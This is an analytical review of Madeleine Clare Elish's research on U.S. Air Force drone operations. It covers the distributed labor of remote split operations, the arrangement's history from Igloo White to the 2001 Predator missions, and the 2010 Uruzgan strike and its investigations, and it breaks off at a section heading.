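# Madeleine Clare Elish on U.S. drone operations and the distributed labor of war

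## What Elish studied, and how the work of one drone flight is divided

Madeleine Clare Elish is an anthropologist who studies what happens to human work when machines take over part of a task. Between 2010 and 2015 she did research in the United States among the people who plan, fly and assess the Air Force's drone operations. They used the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, which are each about the size of a small private plane, carry cameras and missiles, and have no cockpit. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails.

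Elish's drone research produced two texts, the article "Remote Split," published in *Science, Technology, and Human Values* in 2017, and *24/7*, her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University (Elish, 2018). The article and the dissertation's first chapter both cover the history of remote split operations, the Air Force arrangement in which one crew launches and lands a drone near the war and another flies the mission from far away, usually from the United States. Air Force crews first worked this way in September 2001. The dissertation goes on to discuss military judgment, the standing of drone pilots and the border between military and civilian life. It includes the fieldwork, the staffing figures and the argument about distance.

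Both texts rest on a general claim about automation. Elish (2018) argues in *(Dis)Placed Workers* that new machines tend to hide and rearrange human labor, and seldom eliminate it. Drones are a hard case for that claim, since the industry itself calls them "unmanned".

### Fourteen months, mostly among officers

Elish reports fourteen months of fieldwork at six locations in the United States. She dates the full-time part from August 2013 to December 2014, which is longer than fourteen months, so the total presumably leaves out gaps. Access was hard to get. A retired fighter pilot who had worked on early drone planning at the Pentagon introduced her to people at the drone industry's main trade show, and they led her to other contacts. She interviewed active and retired officers, defense contractors, people in the industry and academic researchers. She spent four months as a visiting scholar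 at MIT, where several Air Force officers were writing doctorates on drones, and volunteered for six months with a group that promoted civilian drones and was led mostly by former Air Force officers. She also had long talks with the Office of the Chief Scientist of the Air Force about interviewing pilots, but they were unsuccessful.

In 2010 newspapers were reporting that drone pilots suffered from post-traumatic stress, and Elish began her research by asking how an act at the far end of a video link could do that to a person. *Popular (Mis)Conceptions & the Perpetual Rise of the Machines*, a blog post she wrote midway through the project, still centered on "experiences of agency within human-computer systems." But the officers she met treated the trauma stories as something outsiders brought with them, and talked about schedules, pay, burnout and careers. Their silence about trauma helped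 turn the project toward the study of work, though Elish cautions that it is weak evidence about trauma itself, because an airman who admits to trauma risks removal from duty.

Elish toured ground control stations at a training base, but she never watched a live mission or a training session, and she could not read the training manuals. For how crews learn to interpret what they see, she relies on a partly redacted dissertation by an Air Force officer, Tim Cullen. Her interviews were also weighted toward officers. This matters because, by her own account, every former airman who had publicly condemned the work was an enlisted sensor operator, the crew member who controls the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. Pilots are officers. She also merged individuals into composite characters and gave bases false names, which protects the individuals but prevents anyone from checking a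 quotation against a person or a place. She studied the Air Force, not the separate CIA program, which has drawn most of the legal controversy over targeted killing.

### From the runway to Nevada

Elish pieced together the course of a flight from interviews and Air Force accident reports. The flight starts at a base fairly near the war, where a launch and recovery crew works in a ground control station, the room or trailer of screens and controls from which a pilot and a sensor operator fly the aircraft. The crew steers the drone over a direct radio link, which requires a clear line of sight between the antenna and the aircraft. The crew coordinates takeoff with the base's air traffic controllers, flies the drone up to a set altitude and checks its systems. Then, by telephone or in a text chat room, the crew hands the drone over to another crew in the United States.

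From then on the signal travels much farther. An antenna on the drone links to a commercial satellite that the military leases. The satellite sends the data down to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, or possibly to a site in Italy, and fiber-optic cables carry them under the ocean to bases in the United States. Elish puts the resulting delay at three seconds, a second and a half in each direction. A pilot in Nevada therefore sees the aircraft tilt a second and a half after it happens, and the correction takes just as long to reach the aircraft. Crews can manage this delay at altitude but not close to a runway, and the satellite link also drops out fairly often, so a local crew has to handle takeoff and landing. *SLR*, a page from Creech Air Force Base, the Nevada base best known for drone flying, gives the same reason for the local radio link.

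The mission crew in the United States works in a trailer about the size of a shipping container. The pilot and the sensor operator sit side by side, with a mission coordinator nearby, in front of at least six screens of video, maps, flight data and chat windows. One pilot told Elish it felt like the "worst designed system in history". Most Air Force drone missions support American troops on the ground, so the crew also works with a controller who travels with those troops, and with a commander and a military lawyer in the region. Screeners, the analysts who watch the drone's video and report what it shows, may be in Florida. Derek Gregory's *Drone geographies* describes much the same arrangement and adds an air operations center in Qatar, where senior officers and lawyers follow the missions. A 2010 mission over the Afghan province of Uruzgan, in which judgment was divided among many people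 in this way, ended with dozens of civilians dead.

Elish's description dates from the 2010s, and the first step it describes is now changing. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* reported a test in July 2021 in which a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada controlled a Reaper's automatic takeoff and landing by satellite. Until then, every takeoff and landing had required a specialized crew on site. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, all Reaper crews in training at one large school now certify on the new method in a simulator. Where this method works, the flight no longer needs a launch crew. Crews still fly the mission itself remotely. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026), a remote "Mission Control Element" crew was flying a Reaper that crashed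 in August 2025 in the Central Command region, which includes most of the Middle East.

### Two hundred and ten people

Elish takes her staffing figures from a 2014 work by Michael Kreuzer, a career Air Force officer. By his count, a full day of coverage, with four aircraft flying four missions in twenty-four hours, takes 210 people, 61 of them near the war and 149 in the United States. The total includes 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and 56 intelligence analysts.

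The two people whom films and newspapers show at the controls make up just under one percent of the operation. All 28 pilots and sensor operators make up 13 percent, and there are twice as many intelligence analysts. The other 126 people, or 60 percent, include an unspecified number of legal analysts and presumably the people who maintain the aircraft and the communications.

The crews' working hours help explain why one pair of seats needs fourteen pairs of people. According to Elish, a crew typically flies two stints of three to four hours in a ten-hour day, four days a week, so one pair covers 24 to 32 of the week's 168 hours. Keeping a single set of controls occupied therefore takes six or seven pairs, and more are needed to cover leave, training, and launching and landing the aircraft overseas.

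Gregory counts 192 people for the same kind of operation, 18 fewer than Elish, and 133 of them work outside the combat zone. In both counts, about seven people in ten work outside it. Neither count covers all the labor. Elish points out that her figures leave out the people who build the aircraft and write the software, and that the researcher chooses where to stop counting.

The figures are also old, and no newer total of the same kind seems to be public. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, confirms the two-person crew, notes that the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and finds too few pilots and sensor operators for the Reaper. Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) reports 56 round-the-clock "combat lines" and roughly 135 Reapers. At four aircraft per line, 56 lines would need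 224. The Air Force must therefore be using fewer aircraft per line than the 210 figure assumes, and that figure is best read as describing the early 2010s.

Elish sorts the work into five kinds of role. The table shows where each is performed and what she reports about who does it.

| Role | Where | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft and controlling its weapons | Near the war for takeoff and landing, otherwise in the United States | Air Force pilots; launch crews are often contractors |
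| Controlling the cameras and other sensors | The same two places | Enlisted sensor operators; launch crews are often contractors |
| Maintaining the aircraft and equipment | The base near the war | Almost always contractors |
| Analyzing what the sensors pick up | Several bases at once | Air Force analysts and some contractors |
| Verifying information and deciding what to do next, including legal review | Several bases at once | Commanders, planners and military lawyers |

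Elish's account of contractors comes from her interviews, which she checked against company announcements. In 2009, for example, Battlespace Flight Services won its second Predator support contract in a row. Such announcements confirm that contractors do this work, but not how much of it, and Elish herself alternates between saying that launch crews are "often" and "usually" civilians. The arrangement is odd in either case, because many of the people closest to the fighting are civilian employees, while the people in uniform who fire the missiles drive home after a shift in Nevada or New York.

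Elish therefore writes about "drone operations", the whole network of people and machines that keeps a drone working, rather than "the drone". The word "drone" was also sensitive in the field. The Air Force had switched to "remotely piloted aircraft" in 2010, apparently to acknowledge the human role, and one commander joked that he would end the interview if she used "the d-word". Her deeper reason for writing about operations is responsibility. Some scholars write that drones "see", "stare" or "want". Elish objects that such language creates actors whom no court or public can hold to account, and draws attention away from the people who could answer for what happened.

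### Distance and its best defenders

Most critical writing on drones is about how distance affects the person who kills. The usual starting point is David Grossman's *On Killing* (1995). Grossman argued that people have a natural resistance to killing and that distance weakens it. The distance can be physical, but it can also come from contempt for the enemy or from a screen between killer and target. If he is right, a pilot thousands of miles away should find killing easier than almost anyone before.

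Drone crews point out that a bomber pilot drops a bomb and flies away, while they may watch a man for weeks, see him with his children, and keep the drone overhead after the strike to assess the damage. They like to say that they are eighteen inches from the war, the distance from their eyes to the screen.

The better distance theorists answer that seeing someone is not the same as being near him. Gregory sets out the reasoning of the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. The crew can see the target but the target cannot see the crew, which makes violence easier. The crew also no longer experiences the act and its result together. Gregory adds details that are hard to dismiss. The video has no matching sound. Crews hear American troops over the radio, sometimes under fire, but hear nothing from the Afghans on the screen, so any closeness they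 develop is with their own side. One sensor operator said that over his first months the work felt more and more real even as he became emotionally distant. And because lawyers, commanders and analysts all watch the same video, a killing becomes a procedure rather than any one person's act.

That last step brings Gregory close to Elish, since it makes the division of labor one of the ways in which distance works. Elish does not claim to refute any of this, and she declines to judge whether drones make killing easier or harder, a question her fieldwork could not have settled. She objects that a theory of the drone operator explains little about the contractor who repairs the aircraft or the analyst in Virginia. Chamayou could fairly answer that a moral inquiry should begin with the crew because they release the missile. But an explanation of how one person comes to fire does not explain how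 an air force keeps the operation going around the clock for years. To explain that, Elish borrows an approach from the anthropologist Daniel Hoffman, who studied militia fighters in West Africa as workers and asked about their pay, security and terms of employment. She adds that American pilots are far less precarious and far less exposed to danger than those fighters.

### A war down the road

Elish's attention to labor leads her to argue that a good part of the drone war goes on close to home, in a form too ordinary to notice. As of 2016, Air Force and Air National Guard personnel were working on drone operations in fourteen states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania. Journalists and scholars generally say instead that Americans barely notice their wars because the fighting is far away.

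Elish's best evidence is in small, local details. At one base that had replaced its F-16 fighters with Reapers, a long-serving administrator told her that the jets had been loud and obvious, while the new mission was "out of sight, out of mind", behind a wall and with all the aircraft overseas. Outside another gate, five to ten protesters, mostly of retirement age, stood along a two-lane suburban highway at the afternoon shift change. A commander said that his pilots knew better than to tell a stranger what they did.

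This shows how the military can wage war from a base without the neighbors noticing much, but not that such bases explain the indifference of a whole country. Elish cites a 2011 Pew Research Center survey in which more than half of Americans said the wars since 2001 had made little difference to their lives. The United States still had large ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan that year, so the indifference must have had other sources as well. Elish calls drone operations "a contributing factor", and her evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

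Elish distinguishes the battlefield from the "warzone" to connect the near and far parts of the war. The battlefield is where people are wounded and die. The "warzone" includes every place where people carry out the war or suffer it, so a trailer in Nevada is part of it, as is an Afghan road. Commanders at Creech reportedly took a similar view when they put signs on the doors of ground control stations telling crews that they were entering Central Command's area of responsibility. Combat-zone tax benefits, however, apply only to an official list of places, all of them abroad, and only to military personnel, so a civilian contractor on a base in Afghanistan cannot claim them.

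A word this broad can blur the difference between someone who works in a war and someone who may die in it. Gregory stresses this difference, noting that drones move virtually all of the risk onto people overseas. Elish says that she does not mean to belittle the places where the bombs fall, but she did no fieldwork among the people who live there. Madiha Tahir, a scholar and journalist who has done fieldwork in Pakistan, objects to accounts that center on the drone operator because they miss what happens on the ground, from the sources of intelligence to the people who track the drones from below. Gregory reports that the people Tahir met wanted the killing to stop and did not ask for transparency or accountability.

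## How the Air Force came to divide war this way

In her dissertation, Elish calls the way drone operations divide the work of war "neither obvious nor necessary". She wrote "Remote Split" to challenge the story told in most histories of drones, which trace the aircraft from Civil War balloons through radio-controlled torpedoes and target planes to the Predator, and present the crew in Nevada as the natural last step. Crews flew the Predator in the Balkan wars in 1995, but nobody flew it by remote split until 2001. By her account, Canada did without the arrangement, and Britain adopted it only in 2012.

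The early Predator, by contrast, required all of its support equipment to be in one place, according to a profile by the Federation of American Scientists. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a set of government documents with commentary, places the crews who flew the aircraft over Bosnia in 1996 at Taszar, Hungary.

The aircraft can fly without remote split, but the Air Force could not necessarily have chosen that arrangement at any time. Elish says that crews in the Balkans stayed fairly close because of limits on how quickly and securely the military could send data, so part of the six-year gap was spent waiting for better communications.

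Elish's larger question is how officers came to think it sensible to divide an attack among people on different continents. She answers it with a few episodes since the Second World War, which she says are neither a complete history nor a story of steady progress. She chose them partly because they mattered to the officers she met. Drone pilots looking for predecessors, for example, told her that they identified with the crews of Vietnam gunships, not with the units that had worked with the Firebee, an early drone. Choosing episodes this way makes sense for an anthropologist but is riskier for a historian, because people who want a respectable past tend to remember the parts that suit them.

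Elish refers readers to Katherine Chandler's history of earlier drones for the aircraft's origins. Chandler also refuses to treat human and machine as separate. But she traces the drones, while Elish traces the division of work, so Elish's history includes systems whose aircraft had crews on board.

### Gunners, sensors and bombers

Elish begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who tried during the Second World War to build a device to help antiaircraft gunners hit moving planes. Gunners in the previous war had worked out a plane's future position by hand from printed tables. Wiener reasoned that the gun and the person aiming it formed one system, and that an engineer had to describe both in the same terms. He never got the device to work during the war, but the idea grew into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Claude Shannon's mathematical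 theory of communication added the idea that information is a message a sender can encode and transmit, regardless of its original context. Elish finds both ideas in remote split, which treats people and machines as parts of a single system and the data on a screen as an accurate representation of a distant place.

Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972, put something like this into practice. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who trusted statistical management, wanted to stop North Vietnam from moving people and supplies down the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. The Jasons, a group of elite scientists, proposed an electronic barrier. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors into the jungle to detect movement, sound and scent. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a secret base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts tracked the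 triggered sensors on screens and computers predicted where the traffic would go next. The base sent coordinates to a bomber pilot, who probably saw only treetops below.

Operation Igloo White cost at least $6 billion and, in the judgment of most historians, failed. Humidity and dead batteries disabled many of its sensors. Within weeks the North Vietnamese were setting off false alarms by running cattle along unimportant paths and hanging up bags of animal urine, and they also began to send supplies by sea. The analysts nevertheless produced statistics that suggested success, and the Defense Department kept presenting them while its own officials disputed their validity. One Pentagon visitor in 1968 compared the operation's base to the Cathedral of Notre Dame. The following year General William Westmoreland, who had commanded the American forces in Vietnam, predicted that data links and computers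 would soon locate and target an enemy almost instantly.

Igloo White gave the sensing, the analysis and the bombing to different people decades before the Predator. Eric Herter, a veteran who had taken part, gave an early description of what that was like when he testified in 1971 at a public meeting of the antiwar Winter Soldier movement. He said the programmers at the base committed no warlike act themselves. The people who planted the sensors never watched them work, and the people who planned the strikes never saw the aircraft that carried them out. The crews didn't see their bombs land, and the damage was assessed by someone who had not been on board. Herter said that "no man plays a single decisive part" in this chain, and that it was hard to feel responsible.

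Herter spoke as an opponent of the war, and his testimony can't establish how the others felt. But it helps Elish in her dispute with the theorists of distance, because his bomber crews were in aircraft above the people they bombed. A distance theorist could reply that not seeing the bomb land is itself a kind of distance. But that distance came from how planners had divided the work, and it didn't require crews to operate from another continent.

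### Precision, networks and live video

The Gulf War of 1991 added a moral argument for air power. Television showed video from cameras on bombs as they approached their targets, and reporters repeated a manufacturer's slogan, "One target, one bomb". A military spokesman said that fewer than one in a thousand of the guided weapons had gone astray into civilian areas. GAO later audited the weapons' performance and concluded that many of the Defense Department's and manufacturers' claims were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. By then, Elish argues, the public case for air power had changed. Air forces had valued bombing for its destructiveness for much of the century, but its defenders could now present it as humane because it was accurate.

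Pentagon planners of the 1990s built a program on such hopes and called it the Revolution in Military Affairs. Soviet theorists had worked out much of it in the 1970s and 1980s while watching Western technology, and an office under Andrew Marshall at the Pentagon adapted it for American use. Admiral William Owens, one of its chief promoters, expected complete information to clear away the "fog of war". Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski wanted the armed forces to work as a network of linked nodes and cited American business as the model. Once planners think of the sensor, the analyst and the shooter as nodes, their locations matter much less.

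During the wars in the Balkans, generals at the Pentagon could watch the Predator's video in their offices. General Wesley Clark reportedly called a commander to ask when he was going to do something about two Serb tanks at the end of a bridge. Planners had expected networks to push decisions down to units in the field, but here the video made it tempting for a general to bypass his subordinates. Lawyers also became more involved in the fighting. According to the political scientist Richard Betts, NATO's lawyers insisted during the Kosovo campaign of 1999 that someone directly observe every target shortly before an attack. Betts thought this effectively made the lawyers tactical commanders. A drone that can watch one spot for a day is well suited to such a rule.

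### The trigger in Germany

Elish relies on the journalist Richard Whittle for the events of 2000 and 2001. Whittle covered the Pentagon for more than twenty years and interviewed many of the participants for his 2014 book *Predator*. Two men who ran the missions, Mark Cooter of the Air Force and Alec Bierbauer of the CIA, later told much the same story in a discussion of their memoir for the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Nation* (2021). Their agreement supports Whittle's account, but Cooter had helped Whittle with at least one document, so the accounts aren't fully independent.

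In 2000 the White House wanted to find Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. The Air Force normally sent two to four Predators and a large team to an established base in the region. The Taliban would not allow that, and the country that agreed to host the aircraft didn't want a large military presence. Bierbauer remembered a limit of ten people, which he called "very arbitrary". The Air Force therefore kept a small launch team near Afghanistan and put the mission crew at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, which Cooter's team called "split operations". Slides from the same talk (Mitchell Institute, 2021) list fifteen missions that year. The crew filmed bin Laden at least twice, but the aircraft was unarmed.

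The Air Force was already working on an armed Predator, which General John Jumper wanted for hitting the mobile targets that pilots had struggled to find and strike over Kosovo. Elish, following other writers, calls the hunt for bin Laden the main motive, but documents at the National Security Archive contradict her. Jumper announced the decision to arm the Predator on May 1, 2000, nearly two months before the CIA's director agreed to fly even an unarmed one over Afghanistan. The State Department then nearly stopped the project with an opinion that an armed drone was a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Richard Clarke of the National Security Council replied that a cruise missile has a warhead, while the Predator was only a platform, with landing gear so that it could return. The Pentagon declared the tests lawful in December.

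Arming the aircraft raised legal problems for the crew at Ramstein. Government lawyers told Cooter's team that it would have to inform Germany, because the crew would in effect be launching missiles from there even though the aircraft took off elsewhere. It was also unclear who could lawfully fire, because the shot would be part of a covert action outside any declared war, and the president's authorization covered the CIA but not an Air Force officer.

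A general who served as liaison between the CIA and the military told Whittle about one proposed solution. Engineers would wire an extra switch into the controls at Ramstein. Air Force officers would fly the aircraft and handle every other part of the mission, and a CIA officer would then press the switch. People on the project called it the "monkey switch" because the job was simple enough for a monkey.

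Nobody seriously tested the switch, but it is the best example in Elish's history of people using hardware to settle who was responsible. The CIA officer would have pressed the button only to make the killing legally the CIA's act, contributing no flying skill and perhaps no judgment of his own. Elish objects that this follows the letter of the law but not its spirit. It would also have left half the problem unsolved, because an officer pressing a button at Ramstein is still firing from Germany.

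The team considered other sites, including a ship, which Cooter disliked. The project's lead scientist, a contractor to whom Whittle gives the alias "Werner", found the solution. A couple of years earlier, Werner had suggested that pilots could fly their missions from Nevada and go home for dinner, and an Air Force officer had assured him that "we will never operate that way". Now he worked out the connection that crews still use, an undersea cable to Germany and a satellite link, as Whittle explained to Holland Michel in *The Drone That Started It All*. According to Whittle, the purpose was to have the crew pull the trigger on American soil instead of German soil. Every command to the aircraft still passed through Germany, so the solution works only if a strike takes place where the crew pulls the trigger, not where the signal travels.

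Moving the controls left open the question of who should fire. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that senior officials agreed on August 1, 2001 that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator, but did not decide who would authorize the strike or who would pull the trigger. Two CIA officials had said that either of them would be happy to do it. George Tenet, the agency's director, was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority.

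After September 11 the government stopped hesitating. The team began flying its equipment out the next day, and on September 17 a crew at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia, flew a Predator over Afghanistan. Elish opens her history with this first period of remote split, describing three Air Force pilots, under orders not to wear their uniforms, who walk into a trailer disguised as part of a construction site. The pilots did not find bin Laden, but on October 7 a crew at Langley carried out the first lethal drone strike from another continent. The CIA controlled how the aircraft was used and Air Force officers flew it, so the two institutions still shared the act that the monkey switch would have assigned to one of them.

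### Could it have gone otherwise?

Elish shows that remote split had particular causes. That alone does not show that it could easily have turned out differently, because inevitable events also have particular causes.

Once the mission crew was far away, the satellite delay made a separate launch crew necessary, at least until takeoff and landing were automated. The distance had much more to do with politics than with technology. A host government wanted few Americans on its soil, and lawyers worried about crews firing from Germany. If the German government had agreed to the strikes, crews might have stayed at Ramstein for years.

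Werner's first proposal supports Elish's argument better than the gap between 1995 and 2001 does. Werner suggested the Nevada plan for ordinary reasons of convenience, and the Air Force rejected it. The Air Force accepted the plan only when a legal problem and then a war made it attractive.

But the legal problem cannot explain why the arrangement lasted. The team that had flown from Langley disbanded in May 2002, and a unit of a Nevada squadron took over. By then the United States was openly at war in Afghanistan. Remote split keeps most of the people out of danger and spares the Air Force from sending full crews abroad, and neither advantage depends on the legal problem in Germany. Elish treats Britain's adoption of remote split eleven years later as evidence that it was not inevitable, but it could also mean that a second air force came to want the same advantages. The Air Force would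 probably have adopted something like remote split without the legal problem, though perhaps later and with the crews in Europe.

The longer history, from Wiener to the 1990s, is harder to assess. Cooter describes a team solving one practical problem after another and never mentions cybernetics or Igloo White. Elish could fairly answer that she is looking for "conditions of possibility", the beliefs that made such a plan thinkable and acceptable, and that people seldom notice beliefs of this kind. But a historian who began with strategic bombing or nuclear command could probably find equally convincing precursors. Even after fifty years of cybernetics and a decade of talk about networks, most of the people in the room thought Werner's plan was absurd when he presented it, so the ideas may have been necessary but were clearly not enough.

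Other scholars seem to have used the article more than they have disputed it. In *Tracking and Targeting*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried it, Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) welcome Elish's refusal to tell a story of simple progress. But they say that remote split operations began with the sensors on the Vietnamese supply routes, while Elish more carefully treats Igloo White, the program that used those sensors, as a forerunner.

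Rauch and Ansari's later study, *Waging war from remote cubicles*, uses diaries kept by Air Force drone personnel to examine how the work affects its meaning and morality for them. Rauch and Ansari cite both the article and the dissertation, yet they list remote split operations as one of three characteristics of drone technology. This shorthand works in a study of people who already have these jobs, but it attributes to the technology an arrangement that Elish traces to lawyers, diplomats and planners.

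## The Uruzgan strike of 2010 and the belief in autonomous machines

In the second chapter of her dissertation, Elish examines a belief she calls techno-autonomy, which is that machines act capably on their own, apart from the people who build and maintain them. Crediting the aircraft with an arrangement that people made is a mild case of this belief. Someone who knows that a pilot in Nevada flies the Predator still holds it if they think that the aircraft supplies the facts and the people around it only receive them.

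Elish finds this belief in three "roadmaps" for unmanned aircraft, two from the Air Force (2009 and 2014) and one from the Defense Department (2013). In her reading, the planners treat people as indispensable but never quite good enough. In 2009 the Air Force predicted that by 2047 machines would complete a combat decision in microseconds or less. People would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions instead of making them. Yet its planners wrote that success would depend on how well the system worked with its human users. In 2014 the Air Force argued that its missions involved tasks "on a scale beyond human capability", but near the front of the same roadmap it printed a colonel's tribute to the young drone crews as heirs to the aces of the First World War.

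Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman had already analyzed the 2013 roadmap, and Elish credits them with observing that such documents mix "the descriptive and the promissory", or what exists with what is promised. The Defense Department wrote, for instance, that research was advancing from automatic systems under human control to systems that decide and react without people, as if the first kind would simply develop into the second. It expected to overcome several obstacles within four to eight years, which Weber and Suchman recognized as problems that researchers had failed to solve since the beginnings of artificial intelligence.

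The planners were not entirely naive. In the same roadmap, the Defense Department complained that people in the field said "autonomy" when they meant automation, and stated plainly that crews flew its current drones by remote control. A roadmap is also supposed to describe the future. Elish is more convincing on which failures the planners foresaw. They worried about dropped satellite links, scarce bandwidth and the $25 million a year it cost to lease satellite capacity for fifty aircraft. They did not consider that people might receive the data intact and still not know what was happening on the ground.

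### Four hours of watching

That is roughly what happened in Uruzgan on February 21, 2010. Elish reconstructs the strike from more than 2,000 pages of investigation files, which the military released after freedom of information requests. Derek Gregory examines the same files in more detail in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, and his account fills some gaps in hers.

At three in the morning a U.S. Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with thirty Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles heading toward them. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder 2021) points out that only their location connected the vehicles to the radio calls. The team's air controller nevertheless told the gunship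 crew that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to attack. The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34, and a Predator crew took over the search for grounds to attack.

| Where | Who | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Khod, Uruzgan | The ground commander and his air controller | Intercepted Taliban radio calls, and the Predator pilot's spoken reports |
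| Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | The Predator's pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator, later joined by a safety observer | The drone's video, a radio link to the controller, and typed messages from the screeners |
| Hurlburt Field, Florida | Screeners, some of them contractors | The same video, and typed chat with Nevada and Kandahar, but no link to the controller |
| Kandahar Air Field | The special operations command post | The same video on a large screen, and written reports from the ground |
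| In the air or at a nearby base | The crews of two Kiowa helicopters | Radio only |

The screeners reported at least one child at 5:36 and two children at 5:38. The sensor operator swore and asked where. He doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and said it might be a teenager. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't said "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to call children and so slow to call a rifle. He then told the controller that there were two "possible children". An intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages into the record. According to Gregory, the word "possible" does not appear in the messages as read, although the sergeant maintained that every such call had been a "possible".

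Two hours later the pilot radioed a new count of 21 military-aged males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without checking with the screeners in Florida, the sensor operator guessed that they were about twelve years old, "more towards adolescents or teens", and the pilot passed this on as "early teens". Within a minute the screeners had agreed to "adolescents", and they soon cut the number of adolescents from two to one. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

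Holder observes that nothing on the ground had changed in those two minutes, but the new word made a strike easier to justify. Unless something showed otherwise, the military treated adult men as likely fighters and children as unlikely ones. An armed teenager could count as a fighter. Elish explains the shift with the anthropologist Charles Goodwin's idea of "professional vision". Goodwin showed how police experts at the trial over the beating of Rodney King taught jurors to see King as a threat while he was on the ground, by sorting his movements into professional categories. The drone crew also had professional categories for what they saw. Holder says that nobody knowingly relabeled a child in order to kill him. The crew and the controller had already decided who was in the vehicles, and each adjusted an uncertain picture slightly to fit that belief.

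The crew handled the screeners' doubts about the vehicles' route even worse. Around seven o'clock, after two jets had flown over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the controller wondered whether the vehicles were circling to attack from the side. The primary screener typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the American troops to be "flanking". The mission coordinator dismissed this, and the pilot never passed it to the controller.

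By about half past eight, Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the command post in Kandahar, had watched the video and found no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent. A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, was pressing for an attack in the mistaken belief that the vehicles were still approaching Khod. The officers in Kandahar decided instead to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan. To reach him, the officers would have had to type a message to the Predator crew in Nevada, whose pilot would have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on his satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had concluded that the Taliban were surrounding him. He insisted afterward that he had told Kandahar he was about to attack, but the investigators could not find the message.

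At 8:46 the two Kiowa helicopters fired on the vehicles. The Predator crew did not fire. They were saving their one remaining missile for anyone who ran, but the survivors surrendered. The helicopter pilots stopped shooting when they noticed bright clothing and suspected that women were below. The passengers were villagers, including shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical care and men looking for work in Iran. They had no weapons, although the Predator crew had counted three rifles. They belonged to the Hazara minority, which the Taliban persecuted, and according to Holder they had been traveling together at night for safety.

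According to the official U.S. account that Elish cites, the strike killed 16 men and wounded 12 people, including a woman and three children. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the number of dead at "up to 23", so the military did not fully commit to the lower figure.

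Elish writes that the special operations task force authorized the attack. This appears to be a mistake, since Gregory and Holder both say the ground commander did, and the investigators listed his decision among the causes. The correction makes her account of divided judgment more troubling, because several people in the network had read the situation correctly and the commander did not hear from them.

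### Faulting the execution

Elish calls the inquiry an Air Force investigation, but an Army officer, Major General Timothy McHale, led it. He named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to engage, and ill-defined terminology. One of the ill-defined terms was "positive identification," the judgment that a person or object is a legitimate target. The crew used it for spotting a rifle. When McHale's team asked other personnel to define the term, they gave different answers or said they weren't sure.

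McHale was harshest about the crew, whom he described as "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets". The transcript supports this description, since they talked about how much they hoped to shoot. But Robert Otto, an Air Force general, then conducted a second investigation of the crew and thought McHale had overstated their part. Otto was judging his own service, but Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* gives independent reason to take him seriously. The transcript records everything the crew said and heard, but it includes other people only when they spoke to the crew by radio, which makes Nevada look like the center of the operation. It is also easy to misread. Just before the strike, the sensor operator told the mission coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" The journalist Andrew Cockburn took this as a reminder to concentrate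 on the attack. The safety observer explained to investigators that crews typed "kill chain" into the chat room to keep people from cluttering it with irrelevant messages.

General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior, and admonished two junior ones. He also ordered retraining. Elish adds that the military could not discipline the primary screener because she worked for a contractor. According to Gregory, she had tried to tell the crew that the vehicles were leaving. In this case the gap in military authority protected someone who had read the video fairly well, but it would also protect a careless screener.

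Elish argues that McHale faulted how people had carried out the procedures but did not question the reasoning behind them. In her account, the crew's offense became a lack of professionalism rather than racism or cruelty, and the institution kept its reputation because its rules were sound on paper. Holder supports her, noting that McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and that his team never asked why the people watching had shown so little interest in whether the passengers were fighters.

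The record supports a somewhat more favorable view of McHale. He recommended that the military stop using the term "military-aged male" because it had come to presume hostility, and McChrystal agreed. McHale was therefore criticizing how people reasoned as well as how well they followed instructions. Cowan's advice also complicates Elish's argument. He applied the existing rules to the same video and concluded that there were no grounds for an airstrike, so perhaps the rules would have worked if someone had followed them. But Cowan also told the investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". Under the rules of engagement, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate, and the vehicles were by then at least twelve kilometers from Khod and driving away. If a careful lawyer could consider them an imminent threat and still advise against striking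 them, the rule did very little to protect the passengers. Elish's criticism holds for that rule, though not for everything McHale examined.

### The links that crews built

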